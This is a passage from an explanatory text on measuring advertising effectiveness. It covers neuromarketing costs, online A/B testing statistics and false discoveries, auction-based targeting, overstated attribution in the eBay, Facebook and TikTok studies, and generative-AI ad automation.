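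If activity in the accumbens correlates with sales, a seller can use it to forecast them even if researchers misidentify the feeling it reflects. But a copywriter who wants to improve the next advertisement needs to know which feeling it is. Without that knowledge, an explanation of the scan is about as hard to check as Dichter's explanation of why men like cars.

### Cost against an online experiment

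Venkatraman and colleagues scanned 33 people for 40 minutes each, a total of 22 hours, or about 36 minutes per commercial. If scanner time costs $600 an hour, then with the $40 paid to each volunteer, testing a commercial costs about $390 before setup, staff and analysis. For comparison, if 0.5 percent of viewers click an online advertisement, the rule for coupon replies implies that detecting a 20 percent difference in clicks between two versions takes 400 clicks on each, or 80,000 showings of each. At half a cent per showing, that is $400 per version.

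The prices are similar, but the online seller's $400 also buys 80,000 showings to real potential customers. The online test measures clicks directly, while a brain scan gives only indirect evidence of how people will respond. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, researchers scanned smokers as they looked at banners from a real anti-smoking campaign. Banners that produced brain patterns typical of negative emotion and vividness had drawn fewer clicks online. This finding may help health campaigners understand the effects of fear, but the campaign could already identify its best banner from the click-through rates.

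The comparison is closer when the seller cares about sales. Online tests measure sales badly unless they reach huge numbers of people, so the alternatives to the scanner are also weak proxies. Suppose a seller scans volunteers watching 37 advertisements and picks the one with the strongest signal, and the signal's correlation with the true effect on sales is 0.32, the figure for songs. The chosen advertisement's effect on sales will on average be 0.68 standard deviations better than a typical advertisement's. A seller with a perfect measure of sales would do nearly as well by choosing the better of two advertisements. Picking the best of 37 by brain signal applies 5.2 bits of optimization power to the signal but only about 2 bits to sales.

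The method also doesn't become more efficient with scale. Testing 1,000 advertisements this way would take about 600 hours of scanning and nearly 900 volunteers, and the seller would have to begin again for the next round. In Venkatraman and colleagues' study, the signals that are cheaper to record added nothing reliable to a questionnaire, although Fox School of Business (2022) suggests that marketers save money by recording only the signal that fits their goal. *Perspective-taking in video advertising*, a recent EEG study, warns against using such measures alone to judge an advertisement.

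Brain measurement makes the most sense for a few expensive decisions that a seller can't test in the market first, such as a film's trailer or a national television campaign. For a brand with $500 million in sales, even a slightly better choice would repay a $15,000 scanning bill. But television advertisers usually finish only one commercial, so they have no finished alternatives to compare.

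## Online experiments and how large their effects are

Unlike most television advertisers, a website owner can show real customers two finished versions of a page on the same day, using software to assign the customers at random and count what they buy. Some companies run thousands of these experiments a year and record the failures as well as the successes, so they have the best evidence of how much a typical change is worth.

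### How a platform runs an experiment

An online shop might test whether larger product photos raise sales. When a visitor arrives, the software uses a formula to turn her account number into an effectively random number from 0 to 99. Visitors with numbers below 50 see the old page, and the rest see the new one. The formula always gives the same person the same number, so she sees the same version whenever she returns. If the shop assigned each visit separately, she might find a coat on the new page and buy it on the old one, and the shop wouldn't know which page led to the sale.

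Each experiment uses a different formula to assign people to groups, so one person can take part in many at once. Because two changes may interact, some engineers once wanted to test every combination, but Azevedo and colleagues report that the industry settled on running tests in parallel and analyzing each one separately.

The shop chooses its main metric before the test begins. Large platforms record thousands of metrics, and even if a change did nothing, about 25 in every 1,000 would show a statistically significant improvement by luck, so an experimenter who chose the metric afterward could almost always claim a success.

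The metric also determines how many people the test needs. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use a general version of the rule for coupon replies:

users per version = 16 × variance of the metric ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting)²

If 3.7 percent of visitors normally buy, a test needs about 41,600 visitors per version to detect a 10 percent improvement, and about 4.2 million to detect a 1 percent improvement. In an eBay test of larger photographs, the standard deviation of customers' responses was around 1,000 times the estimated effect, according to *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects in digital experimentation* (2014). By the same calculation, a test needs 16 million people per version to reliably detect an effect that small.

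Most tests run for whole weeks, because people behave differently on weekends. The shop should also decide in advance when to stop, because someone who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90 percent confidence. It estimates that this raised the share of false discoveries among those experiments from 33 to 40 percent.

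When the test ends, engineers check for faults before they trust the result. For example, if visitors reach the new page through a redirect and the old one directly, the new page will load more slowly and score worse than it should. If the result holds up, the firm launches the new version to everyone. Sudijono and colleagues calculate that if testing costs nothing, Netflix would gain more by launching ideas on weaker evidence than the usual 5 percent threshold requires, since an idea can be worth launching before the evidence is conclusive.

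### How many experiments firms run

Thirteen organizations with large testing programs that met in 2018 had together tested more than 100,000 variants in the previous year, an average of about 7,700 each. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) reports that in 2019 eBay was running thousands of experiments a year that affected tens of millions of customers a day. Kohavi and colleagues report that by 2019 the larger companies were starting more than 100 variants every business day, or roughly 25,000 a year.

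Counts of experiments from different sources aren't always comparable. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that Bing and LinkedIn run thousands of experiments a year, while Azevedo and colleagues report hundreds for Bing's search engine. The higher figure may be a count of variants instead of experiments, or may include products other than the search engine.

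The largest counts of online experiments are no higher than the number of tests Capital One ran by mail, more than 46,000 in a year around 2000. The bigger change is in the number of people in each test. Capital One mailed about 26,000 letters per test, while the average Bing experiment had 19.4 million users. For the same kind of response, the larger audience makes the error from chance about 27 times smaller.

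### How often experiments succeed

Most ideas fail to improve the metric they target, even at companies that are good at testing. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of how often ideas succeed and calculated what share of statistically significant wins would be false if each test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. The table gives the year of the publication behind each estimate, where there is one.

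| Company or source | Published | Ideas that succeed | Significant wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2009 | 33% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 2006 | 20% | 11.1% |
| Bing | 2014 | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 2007 to 2020 | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | | 8% | 26.4% |

If 8 percent of ideas are real improvements, as at Airbnb, 1,000 tests would include 80 real improvements and detect 64 of them. Of the other 920 ideas, 2.5 percent, or 23, would appear to win by chance. So 23 of the 87 apparent wins, a little over a quarter, would be false.

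The companies may count success differently, so the table can't show whether success rates have fallen over time. Azevedo and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Microsoft products with less experience of testing have more significant results, which fits the idea that testing uses up the easy improvements first. Recent estimates of the success rate mostly fall between 10 and 20 percent. Undated figures from Mida, which sells testing software, put it at 13 percent for tests that measured a proxy and 9 percent for tests that measured a business outcome.

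Wins from small tests are more likely to be false. A website for marketers published a test in which a new page design raised conversions by 337 percent. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even at Microsoft's 33 percent success rate, a significant result from a test this small has a 63 percent chance of being false. They had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, and had never seen a change improve conversions by anywhere near 337 percent.

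In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte independently estimated the rate of false wins from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. According to MarketerHire, the platform was Optimizely and the data dated from 2014. Between 18 and 25 percent of results significant at the 5 percent level were false positives, mostly because about 70 percent of the changes had no effect. The experiments came from ordinary customers of the platform, so a high rate of false wins isn't limited to mature products like Bing.

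### The distribution of effects at Bing

Azevedo and colleagues had data on 1,466 experiments at Bing, in areas such as the ranking and layout of search results. Their main metric was search success, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Bing infers this from users' behavior. The average experiment lasted 11 days.

Half of the 1,466 effects measured in Bing experiments fell within a range 0.036 percentage points wide. The typical standard error was 0.029 points, so chance alone would have spread the middle half over about 0.039 points. A typical experiment was therefore indistinguishable from one in which nothing had changed. The largest gain was 1.525 percent, about 24 standard deviations above the average, and this one result accounts for about 40 percent of the variance across all the effects.

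The researchers estimated the tail exponent for search success at 1.15, which means that an effect twice as large is only about 2.2 times rarer. Ideas that gain between 0.2 and 0.4 percent therefore produce about 90 percent as much total gain as those that gain between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, even though there are fewer than half as many of them. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* reports that, in the published version of the study, the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the historical gains. That would be about 29 ideas in a set of 1,466 experiments.

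Faulty experiments could also produce fat tails, since a broken test often gives an extreme result. Azevedo and colleagues therefore dropped experiments with any sign of a fault. They caution against applying their results to smaller or newer products. Other researchers have found fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

The average idea Bing tested was slightly harmful, so launching every idea would have lowered search quality. Screening ideas before the online test didn't help much. In one area, human raters scored ideas and rejected about 20 percent of them, but the scores hardly predicted results with real users.

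### Persuading people and making a page easier to use

A rise in search success means that people found what they wanted more often, not that Bing persuaded them of anything, and they have no reason to resist finding what they want. Many online experiments similarly test changes such as faster loading, fewer hidden links or better results.

A single change can sometimes both persuade and help. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues describe how Amazon moved an offer for its credit card from the home page to the shopping cart, where shoppers could see how much it would save them on the things they were about to buy. The change was worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from giving shoppers better information and how much from reaching them when they were easier to persuade.

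*What works in e-commerce* (Browne and Swarbrick Jones, 2017) pooled more than 6,700 large online experiments, mainly on retail and travel sites. Messages that an item was nearly out of stock raised revenue per visitor by about 3 percent on average. Messages about what other shoppers were doing raised it by a little over 2 percent, and countdown timers and similar signs of urgency raised it by about 1.5 percent. Changes to colors and buttons had almost no effect. Large tests of rounded buttons also found no increase in clicks.

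Browne and Swarbrick Jones worked for Qubit, which sold software for making such changes and so stood to gain from the finding, although the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers independently checked the research. The figures also don't show why the messages work. Scarcity messages include both true statements that two rooms are left, which give a traveler a reason to book now, and false ones, which deceive her. A countdown may bring forward a purchase she would have made the following week, which a short test would count as extra revenue.

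Other experiments change the price. Miller's *An Empirical Meta-Analysis of Online E-commerce Experimentation* describes a Wharton School project covering nearly 2,000 tests by more than 200 companies. According to the abstract of *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, offers on product prices worked best early in a visit, and shipping offers worked best on product and checkout pages. Convert's *Meta-Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* adds that price promotions were among the tests with the largest effects. But discounts reduce the profit on each sale. A seller with a 40 percent gross margin that offers 10 percent off has to sell a third more units to earn the same profit.

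### Why launched gains don't add up

Marketing BS describes a conversation that the author says every testing team has had in some form. The team has run 100 experiments, launched 23 changes and added up their gains to a 28 percent improvement in conversions. An executive asks why conversions are slightly lower than the year before, and the team blames the market, the competition or the mix of visitors. Those explanations may be right, but the 28 percent total would be misleading even in a stable market.

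The most predictable reason is the winner's curse. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would raise sales by 1 percent each and 900 would do nothing, and it launches every idea that shows a statistically significant improvement. The table compares large tests, which have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement, with tests on about a sixth as many users, which have a 20 percent chance.

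| | Large tests | Small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvements launched | 80 | 20 |
| Useless changes launched | about 22 | about 22 |
| Sum of measured gains | 109 points | 92 points |
| Sum of true gains | 80 points | 20 points |

The firm with small tests reports nearly as much progress as the firm with large ones, but makes only a quarter as much. Shrinking the measured effects would correct for this, but *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) points out that the standard method assumes all experiments come from one distribution, which often isn't true. A firm that pools discounts with color changes, for example, will shrink the effects of discounts too much and the effects of color changes too little.

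Gains can also fade after a launch. Regular visitors may click on a new feature just because it is new. If a recommendation box raises clicks by 4 percent in its first week and the effect halves every week, a two-week test will measure an average gain of 3 percent, but after two months almost nothing will be left. Results can also improve over time, when people dislike a new layout until they get used to it. Bing's tests ran for between one and four weeks, too short to show much of either pattern. The two long-run metrics in the data varied no more between experiments than chance would produce, so they can't show whether the short-run gains lasted.

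A real, lasting gain for one team may come at another's expense. A video service may add viewers by drawing them away from the same company's news pages, and a retailer's online sales may grow at the expense of sales in its shops. *Seesaw Experimentation* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, each idea affects two things the company cares about, such as advertising revenue and user satisfaction. The company measures only the one that is its current priority, and launches the idea if that one improves.

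Suppose a company launches every idea that raises the one quantity it measures. The average idea lowers both that quantity and a second, unmeasured one by 0.5 percent. The effects on each have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the correlation between them is −0.3. The company then launches 31 percent of its ideas, and each launch raises the measured quantity by 0.64 percent on average and lowers the other by 0.84 percent. Overall performance keeps falling even though every launch succeeds on its own test, because the average loss is larger than the average gain.

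As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose launching an idea only if its measured gain exceeds a set minimum, or hurdle. In this example the best hurdle is 0.93 percent, and the company launches only 8 percent of its ideas. Each launched idea adds about 1.38 percent to the measured quantity and takes 1.06 percent from the other, for a net gain of about 0.3 percent. The company doesn't have to measure each idea's side effects, but it does need to know roughly how large they usually are.

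The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does. It leaves out measurement error. Li and colleagues also show that fat tails make an overall decline less likely, because the few very large gains offset more of the damage. However, experts at a leading Chinese platform told them that companies rarely track such side effects between products systematically.

### What a thousand experiments a year are worth

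Most online experiments test changes that do almost nothing, so running thousands of them a year doesn't give a firm thousands of times the persuasive power of a firm that runs one. The difference in optimization power, measured in bits, can still be nearly that large. A firm that gets a thousand separate yes-or-no decisions right has picked one out of 2^1000 possible versions of its product, which is 1,000 bits, even if most of those decisions had almost no effect.

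Bing's engineers propose about a thousand ideas a year. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that testing each on 20 million users raises search success by about 4.6 percent in total, compared with 6 percent if the company knew every idea's true effect. Practitioners value even a 1 percent gain at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so this small change in what users do easily pays for the program.

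Gains in revenue have been larger. Microsoft's experimenters credited dozens of revenue-related changes each month with raising Bing's revenue per search by 10 to 25 percent a year. This fits Kohavi and colleagues' statement that the combined monthly gain was usually a low single-digit percentage, since 1 to 2 percent a month compounds to about 13 to 27 percent a year. But revenue per search can also rise because the page shows more advertisements, matches them better or charges more for each click, so it doesn't measure how easily people can be persuaded to buy.

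Among changes clearly meant to persuade, a shop that adopted the three most effective tactics in Browne and Swarbrick Jones's data would gain about 7 percent if each had its average effect and the gains added up. The shop can add a stock counter only once, so further gains have to come from other changes. Doubling sales would take about 70 lasting improvements of 1 percent each, or about 875 tests if one idea in ten succeeds and tests detect 80 percent of the successes. By contrast, a single better advertisement more than halved the cost per reply in one of Hopkins's hand-picked cases.

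Surveys of firms give similar figures. In a 2021 Optimizely survey of 808 companies, about half said experiments had raised their revenue by 10 percent over time. Optimizely sells testing software, and the companies were reporting on their own work, so the true figure may well be lower.

### AI in the testing cycle

AI systems can write variants, build the pages, analyze the results and suggest what to try next. According to a count relayed in *The missing piece*, Anderson's newsletter issue on experimentation, about 37 percent of the AI features in testing platforms rely on specialized models trained on the platform's own data, and only 5 percent run the whole test cycle without a human. The count doesn't show whether AI-run tests find better changes.

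The Bing estimates suggest that AI could help most by supplying more good ideas to test. With the same number of users, testing 20 percent more ideas would raise total gains by about 18 percent, provided the extra ideas were as good as the current ones. A test with 1 million users is worth 75 percent as much as a test with 20 million, so the company could in principle test 20 times as many ideas on smaller groups and gain 15 times as much. That would raise search success by about 69 percent a year, which is impossible if Bing already succeeds on more than 60 percent of searches. Equally good ideas would have to run out well before the company tested 20 times as many.

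AI could therefore add a lot at a very large site that is short of ideas, depending on the kind of ideas it produces. Azevedo and colleagues argue that a company would benefit from more unusual proposals, even if they were worse on average. An AI system that produces many slight variations on the current page would add tests but few chances of a large success.

A small shop may have too little traffic to test many changes quickly. Suppose 2,000 people visit it each day, 3.7 percent of them buy, and an AI system writes ten new versions of its main page for almost nothing. Testing all ten against the old page with enough traffic to detect a 10 percent improvement in any of them would take about 458,000 visitors, or seven and a half months. If the system instead checks the results constantly and stops each test when they look most favorable, it will more quickly make the same mistake as the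 experimenters Berman and colleagues studied.

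## Choosing whom to persuade: targeting and automated bidding

A small shop without enough visitors to compare ten versions of a page can still choose who sees the one it has. Targeting means choosing who sees an advertisement based on what the seller knows or predicts about them. It is much older than software. The Viennese laundry that wrote to bereaved households was targeting, and so was the toothpaste maker that stopped trying to persuade people who didn't brush.

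Unlike a better message, better targeting raises an ad's response rate only by changing who sees it. Suppose 1 percent of a large population are campers, and 2 percent of campers buy a tent after seeing a certain ad, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. If the seller shows the ad to 10,000 people at random, about three buy. If it shows the ad to 10,000 campers, 200 buy, a response rate 67 times higher. Picking out the campers takes about 6.6 bits of selection, the same as picking the best of 100 messages, which raised sales by less than 2 percent in the earlier example. But some of those 200 campers would have bought the tent without the ad.

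### How an advertising auction works

Online platforms mostly sell advertising space one showing at a time. When someone opens a page, the platform instantly auctions the space to advertisers that want to reach them.

Suppose a purchase is worth $40 to a shop before advertising costs. The software predicts a 2 percent chance that a particular person will click on the shop's ad, and a 5 percent chance that she will buy if she does. Her chance of buying is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000, so showing her the ad is worth $40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 cents, and the shop bids that amount.

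In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the minimum it needed to win. If a showing is worth 4 cents to the shop on average and the next-highest bid is 3 cents, the shop pays 3 cents and gains 1 cent on average. Raising its bid to 6 cents would only win it extra showings priced between 4 and 6 cents, which would lose money on average. The shop's best bid is therefore its estimate of what the showing is worth.

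*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes Facebook's modified version of this auction. The advertiser chooses an objective, such as purchases, and can narrow the audience by age, place or interests. Facebook then ranks the competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that the user will take the desired action, and the ad's quality, which it judges partly by how often people hide the ad. If two ads are of equal quality, a bid of $10 per purchase with a 0.5 percent chance of a purchase beats a bid of $40 with a 0.1 percent chance, because the bid times the probability is 5 cents for the first and 4 cents for the second.

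The prediction therefore largely determines who is targeted, so the shop doesn't have to specify what kind of person it is looking for. At $40 per purchase, someone with a 5 percent chance of clicking and a 10 percent chance of then buying is worth a bid of 20 cents, while someone with chances of 0.5 and 2 percent is worth less than half a cent.

Prediction errors cost an advertiser more than they seem to, because it wins auctions most often when its estimate is too high. If the showing in the first example was worth only 2 cents, the shop overpaid by buying it for 3 cents. The winner's curse therefore affects auctions as well as tests.

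### How the prediction is learned

The software learns from records of earlier ad showings. Each record lists what the platform knew about the person and the ad, and whether the person clicked. A simple model gives every fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the total into the probability of a click. If a past visit to the shop's website doubles the odds of a click, it raises a 2 percent prediction to about 4 percent.

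After each showing, the software compares its prediction with the result and adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. If it predicted 2 percent and the person clicked, the error is 0.98 and the weights go up. If the person didn't click, the error is −0.02 and the weights go down slightly. When two people in 100 click, the upward and downward errors each total 1.96, so the prediction settles at 2 percent. If interest in the ad fades and only one in 100 clicks, the downward errors outweigh the upward ones and the prediction falls.

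The software learns faster from clicks than from purchases because clicks are more common. At the rates in the shop's example, 1,000 showings produce 20 clicks and one purchase. The platform learns about purchases through a conversion pixel, a small piece of code that advertisers add to pages such as the order confirmation. When a customer loads the page, the code reports the purchase to the platform. Gordon and colleagues had access to more than 5,000 facts about each Facebook user, including age, number of friends, interests, past responses to ads and up to a month of earlier activity with the advertiser.

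According to Lewis and colleagues, automation has changed the question advertisers ask from "who to hit" to "what should I get". When they wrote, people still had to enter the value of a sale, the budget and the length of the campaign, and the value of a sale is hard to know if the seller can't tell which sales the ads caused. Lewis and colleagues proposed building small random experiments into the bidding software. An advertiser buying through an exchange could not easily do this, because it could track a person's later behavior only if it had won the auction to show her an ad. To learn what people do without the ad, it would also need data on the auctions it lost on purpose.

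### Sales the ad didn't cause

Suppose 1,000 of a shop's regular customers see an ad and 50 of them buy. Of 1,000 similar people who don't see it, 48 buy. The shop credits the ad with 50 sales, but the ad caused only two. These figures are averages over many tests, since a gap of two in a single test of this size could easily be luck. The table compares the regulars with occasional shoppers, again assuming each purchase is worth $40.

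| Per 1,000 people | Regular customers | Occasional shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after seeing the ad (attributed sales) | 50 | 10 |
| Buy without seeing it | 48 | 4 |
| Sales the ad caused | 2 | 6 |
| Bid per showing, from attributed sales | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| What a showing is really worth | $0.08 | $0.24 |

Software rewarded for attributed sales will bid five times as much for the regulars, although showing them the ad is worth only a third as much. If it pays $1 a showing for 1,000 regulars, the shop's report shows $2,000 of profit on $1,000 of advertising. The ads actually added only $80 of profit, so the shop lost $920. As the software gets better at predicting who will buy, it finds more people like the regulars, and the reported return improves.

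The software does this even when it works correctly, because its records cover only people who saw the ad and don't show which two of the 50 sales the ad caused. To measure the ad's effect, the shop has to withhold the ad from some people at random. About 1,900 people are enough to estimate that regulars buy at a rate of 5 percent, give or take half a percentage point. But by the rule for online experiments, reliably detecting the difference between 5 and 4.8 percent takes about 186,000 people in each group.

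### eBay turns off its search ads

eBay ran the best-known test of this problem on its own paid search advertising, which Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report. The company had been buying ads that appeared when people searched for its own name. In 2012 it stopped buying them on the search engines of Yahoo and Microsoft while continuing on Google. Nearly all the lost clicks, about 99.5 percent, came back through the free links on the same results pages.

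Ads on other searches, such as those for a type of product, had a better chance of reaching someone new. eBay turned these ads off on Google for 60 days in regions covering about 30 percent of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. Sales fell by less than 1 percent, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Blake and colleagues estimated a return of −63 percent, meaning each dollar of advertising brought back 37 cents. A standard statistical analysis of the company's ordinary records had produced an estimate above 1,600 percent, even after adjusting for differences between regions and seasons.

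The ads influenced people who were new to eBay or seldom bought there, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't change. The table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. eBay was unusually famous, so the brand result may not apply to a firm that few people search for by name, or to one whose rivals buy ads on its name.

### Why advertisers can't easily check

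Many firms can't find out whether they have eBay's problem. Lewis and Rao checked whether each of their 25 field experiments was large enough to reliably distinguish a campaign with a 50 percent return from one that broke even. Only three were, and the median campaign would have needed about nine times as many people. To distinguish a 10 percent return from breaking even, the median retail campaign would have needed 61 times as many people, and the median campaign for a financial firm 1,241 times as many, because new accounts are rare and very valuable.

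Lewis and Rao conclude that competition puts little pressure on firms to spend the right amount, and point out that similar firms in the same industry have vastly different advertising budgets. They expect experiments to favor the largest advertisers, the only ones big enough to learn much from them.

Weak evidence also leaves room for bad methods. Lewis and Rao quote a 2008 article in *Harvard Business Review* by the president of comScore, a company that measured online audiences. He called it "straightforward" to measure an ad's effect by comparing the purchases of people who had and had not seen it, and he reported a 300 percent improvement. Lewis and Rao reply that if this were right, advertising should cost at least ten times what it does.

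### Randomized and statistical estimates at Facebook

A more careful analyst would try to adjust for the differences between people who saw an ad and people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested such adjustments against 15 randomized experiments at Facebook. They found that the adjustments overstated the ads' effects, and that in half of the experiments every method was off by a factor of three.

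*Close Enough?* repeated the comparison with 663 experiments that American advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment covered about 7.3 million people over 30 days. When the advertiser's ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook instead showed the runner-up's ad, which that person would have seen without the campaign.

Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control groups, as if the advertisers had never run an experiment. About a quarter of the people in a typical test group never saw the ad, because they didn't visit Facebook, they didn't scroll far enough, or another advertiser won the auction. The researchers tried to estimate the ad's effect by comparing these people with those who did see it. One method, matching, groups people by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compares purchases within each group. The other, double machine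 learning, also predicts who would have bought anyway and measures purchases beyond that prediction. The table shows the median lift under each method.

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

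With a lift of 5 percent, the ad caused about five of every 105 purchases by people who saw it. The regular customers in the earlier example had a lift of 4.2 percent, so they weren't an extreme case. The lift for page views was nearly six times as large as the lift for final steps, so an advertiser that judged a campaign by website visits would also overestimate its effect on sales.

The statistical methods failed despite using thousands of facts about each person, probably because the facts were out of date. Facebook recorded most of them on the Sunday before a campaign began, but its delivery system kept updating its predictions during the campaign. If someone starts looking for flights on Wednesday, the system may show her an airline's ad that evening, and she may book a ticket on Thursday. In the Sunday data, she looks like someone who wasn't planning a trip. Fixing this would require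 storing all the data the system had at each auction, and there are probably billions of auctions a day. Gordon and colleagues doubt that any platform could justify the cost.

The methods did somewhat better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on remarketing, which shows ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser. Advertisers chose to run these experiments, and each test group had at least a million people, so the typical campaign may be less effective.

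More recent figures from TikTok suggest that the gap persists. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that TikTok's records credited to its own paid advertising with the number that randomized experiments showed the advertising had brought in. In eight comparisons from two markets, the records overstated the effect by between 179 and 334 percent, so between 64 and 77 percent of the credited users would have joined anyway. These figures cover new users of a free app, not purchases, and the researchers chose which comparisons to publish.

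They also built a partial remedy, which uses past experiments to correct each day's attributed figures. It reduced the error by 91 percent when tested against later experiments. After TikTok's teams began moving money according to the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have joined without the ads fell by about 15 percentage points. Other changes may have contributed, since no comparison group kept using the old figures. Still, a large advertiser can apparently reward its software for something much closer to lift.

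### Tracking data and Apple's 2021 change

The conversion pixel lets a platform see what people do on other companies' websites. Nils Wernerfelt and three colleagues, one of them at Facebook's parent company Meta, ran a large experiment to measure what this information is worth to advertisers. For a random part of the audience, the platform stopped using data on purchases made elsewhere and instead used data from its own apps to show ads to people likely to click. Some people saw no ads, which let the researchers estimate how many customers bought because of the ads. For the typical advertiser, losing the outside data raised the cost of each extra customer by roughly a third.

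That is about a quarter fewer new customers for the same money. It also means that software trained on purchases doesn't only find people who would have bought anyway. If it did, losing the data would hardly have changed the number of extra customers. But the comparison was with software that looks for clicks, which are a poor proxy.

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, or more than 8 percent of its 2021 revenue.

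Apple's change weakened both targeting and measurement, and advertisers couldn't easily tell which was hurting them. If an ad causes 100 sales but a fifth of the buyers can't be traced, the platform reports 80 sales, and the ad seems a fifth less effective although it sells as much as before. If the software also gets worse at choosing people, real sales fall too, and the reported figure combines both losses. Someone who saw only that figure might easily conclude that the public had become harder to persuade.

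### Test ads that reach different people

Automated targeting also makes it harder to compare messages. Large platforms let an advertiser test two ads against each other by randomly dividing the audience between them. But within each half, the delivery software still selects the people most likely to respond to that ad, so the two ads can reach different kinds of people. The marketing researchers Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

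Suppose outdoor enthusiasts click on 3 percent of a car company's ads and everyone else clicks on 1 percent, whichever ad they see. One ad shows the car on a mountain road, and the software sends 80 percent of its showings to the enthusiasts. The other shows the car in a city, and the software sends them 30 percent. The mountain ad's click rate is 2.6 percent and the city ad's is 1.6 percent, so the mountain ad looks more than 60 percent better, although the two are equally persuasive.

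The company can still learn from such a test which ad does better when this platform delivers it, but not why, or which picture to put on a billboard. The test combines two sources of optimization power, choosing the message and choosing the person, so an advertiser that credits the whole gain to the message will overestimate how much it has learned about persuasion. A larger test wouldn't help, because the two audiences would still differ. The company would need a test in which the software showed both ads to the same mix of people.

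### Matching ads to personality

Advertisers can also choose the message and the person together. The psychologist Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported the most prominent attempt in 2017, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had "liked", using earlier data that linked particular likes to traits such as extraversion.

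In the first campaign, an online beauty shop showed women either an ad written for extraverts or one written for introverts. Women whose likes matched the ad were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as women whose likes didn't match it. The second campaign matched the wording of ads for a crossword app to people's openness to new experience, and the third advertised a puzzle game to introverts. Across the three, matching raised clicks by up to 40 percent and purchases by up to 50 percent.

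Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in the same journal that the campaigns weren't randomized experiments. Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw each ad, so the women who saw the extravert ad may have differed from those who saw the introvert ad in more than personality. The car company had the same problem. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain the results.

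They have a point, because the software would have to favor the matched pairs in particular. If it had merely found better customers for one of the ads, that ad would have done better with both audiences. But the software looks for people who suit each ad, and it may have found them more easily in the audience whose likes matched. Only Facebook knows exactly whom it picked. The published results can't settle the question, which would take a test that fixed in advance who would see which ad.

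Even if matching caused the whole difference, it produced few extra sales. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, the matched group made about 236 of those purchases and the mismatched group about 154, a difference of about 80.

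## Generative AI that writes, tests and places advertisements

Tailoring ads to different kinds of people takes a separate ad for each kind, and until recently somebody had to write or draw every one. In 2023 Meta and Google began adding text and image generators to the software advertisers use to set up campaigns. A shop can now get fifty headlines, or a new background for a product photo, in seconds and at almost no cost.

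Generative AI removes the cost of making a variant but not the cost of testing it. Suppose a designer charges $200 for an online banner, and showing it to enough people to detect a 20 percent difference in clicks costs $400. A generator cuts the total from $600 to about $400. If the ad is a short film that costs $100,000 to shoot, the same generator cuts the total by more than 99 percent. Cheap generation therefore matters most for video and for small sellers who could never afford a designer.

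Generative AI also lets an ad platform write ads, auction the space, analyze the results and write new ads continuously. In the older arrangement, the platform auctioned the space, but an agency wrote the ads, an analyst read the results, and the agency wrote new ads a few weeks later.

### An automated campaign, step by step

Meta calls its version Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a set of automated settings and campaign types that let Meta's software decide the audience, placement, budget and content. Google's counterpart, Performance Max, runs one campaign across Google's search engine, YouTube, Gmail and other services.

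Suppose a shop wants to sell rain jackets through Advantage+. It supplies an objective, such as purchases, along with a budget, a country and some photos, videos and text. It doesn't have to say who its customers are.

The software then makes versions of an advertisement. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), executives said the company's tools can make new images from an advertiser's existing material, including videos. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes Ads Creative Studio, which turns one video into several by changing its length, sound, captions or closing scene.

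Next the software picks a version for each person. Meta used to score every possible ad separately. In the second quarter of 2026 it introduced a system that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to consider an ad's content and a person's preferences together to predict the best ad for that person. The ad then competes in the auction like any other.

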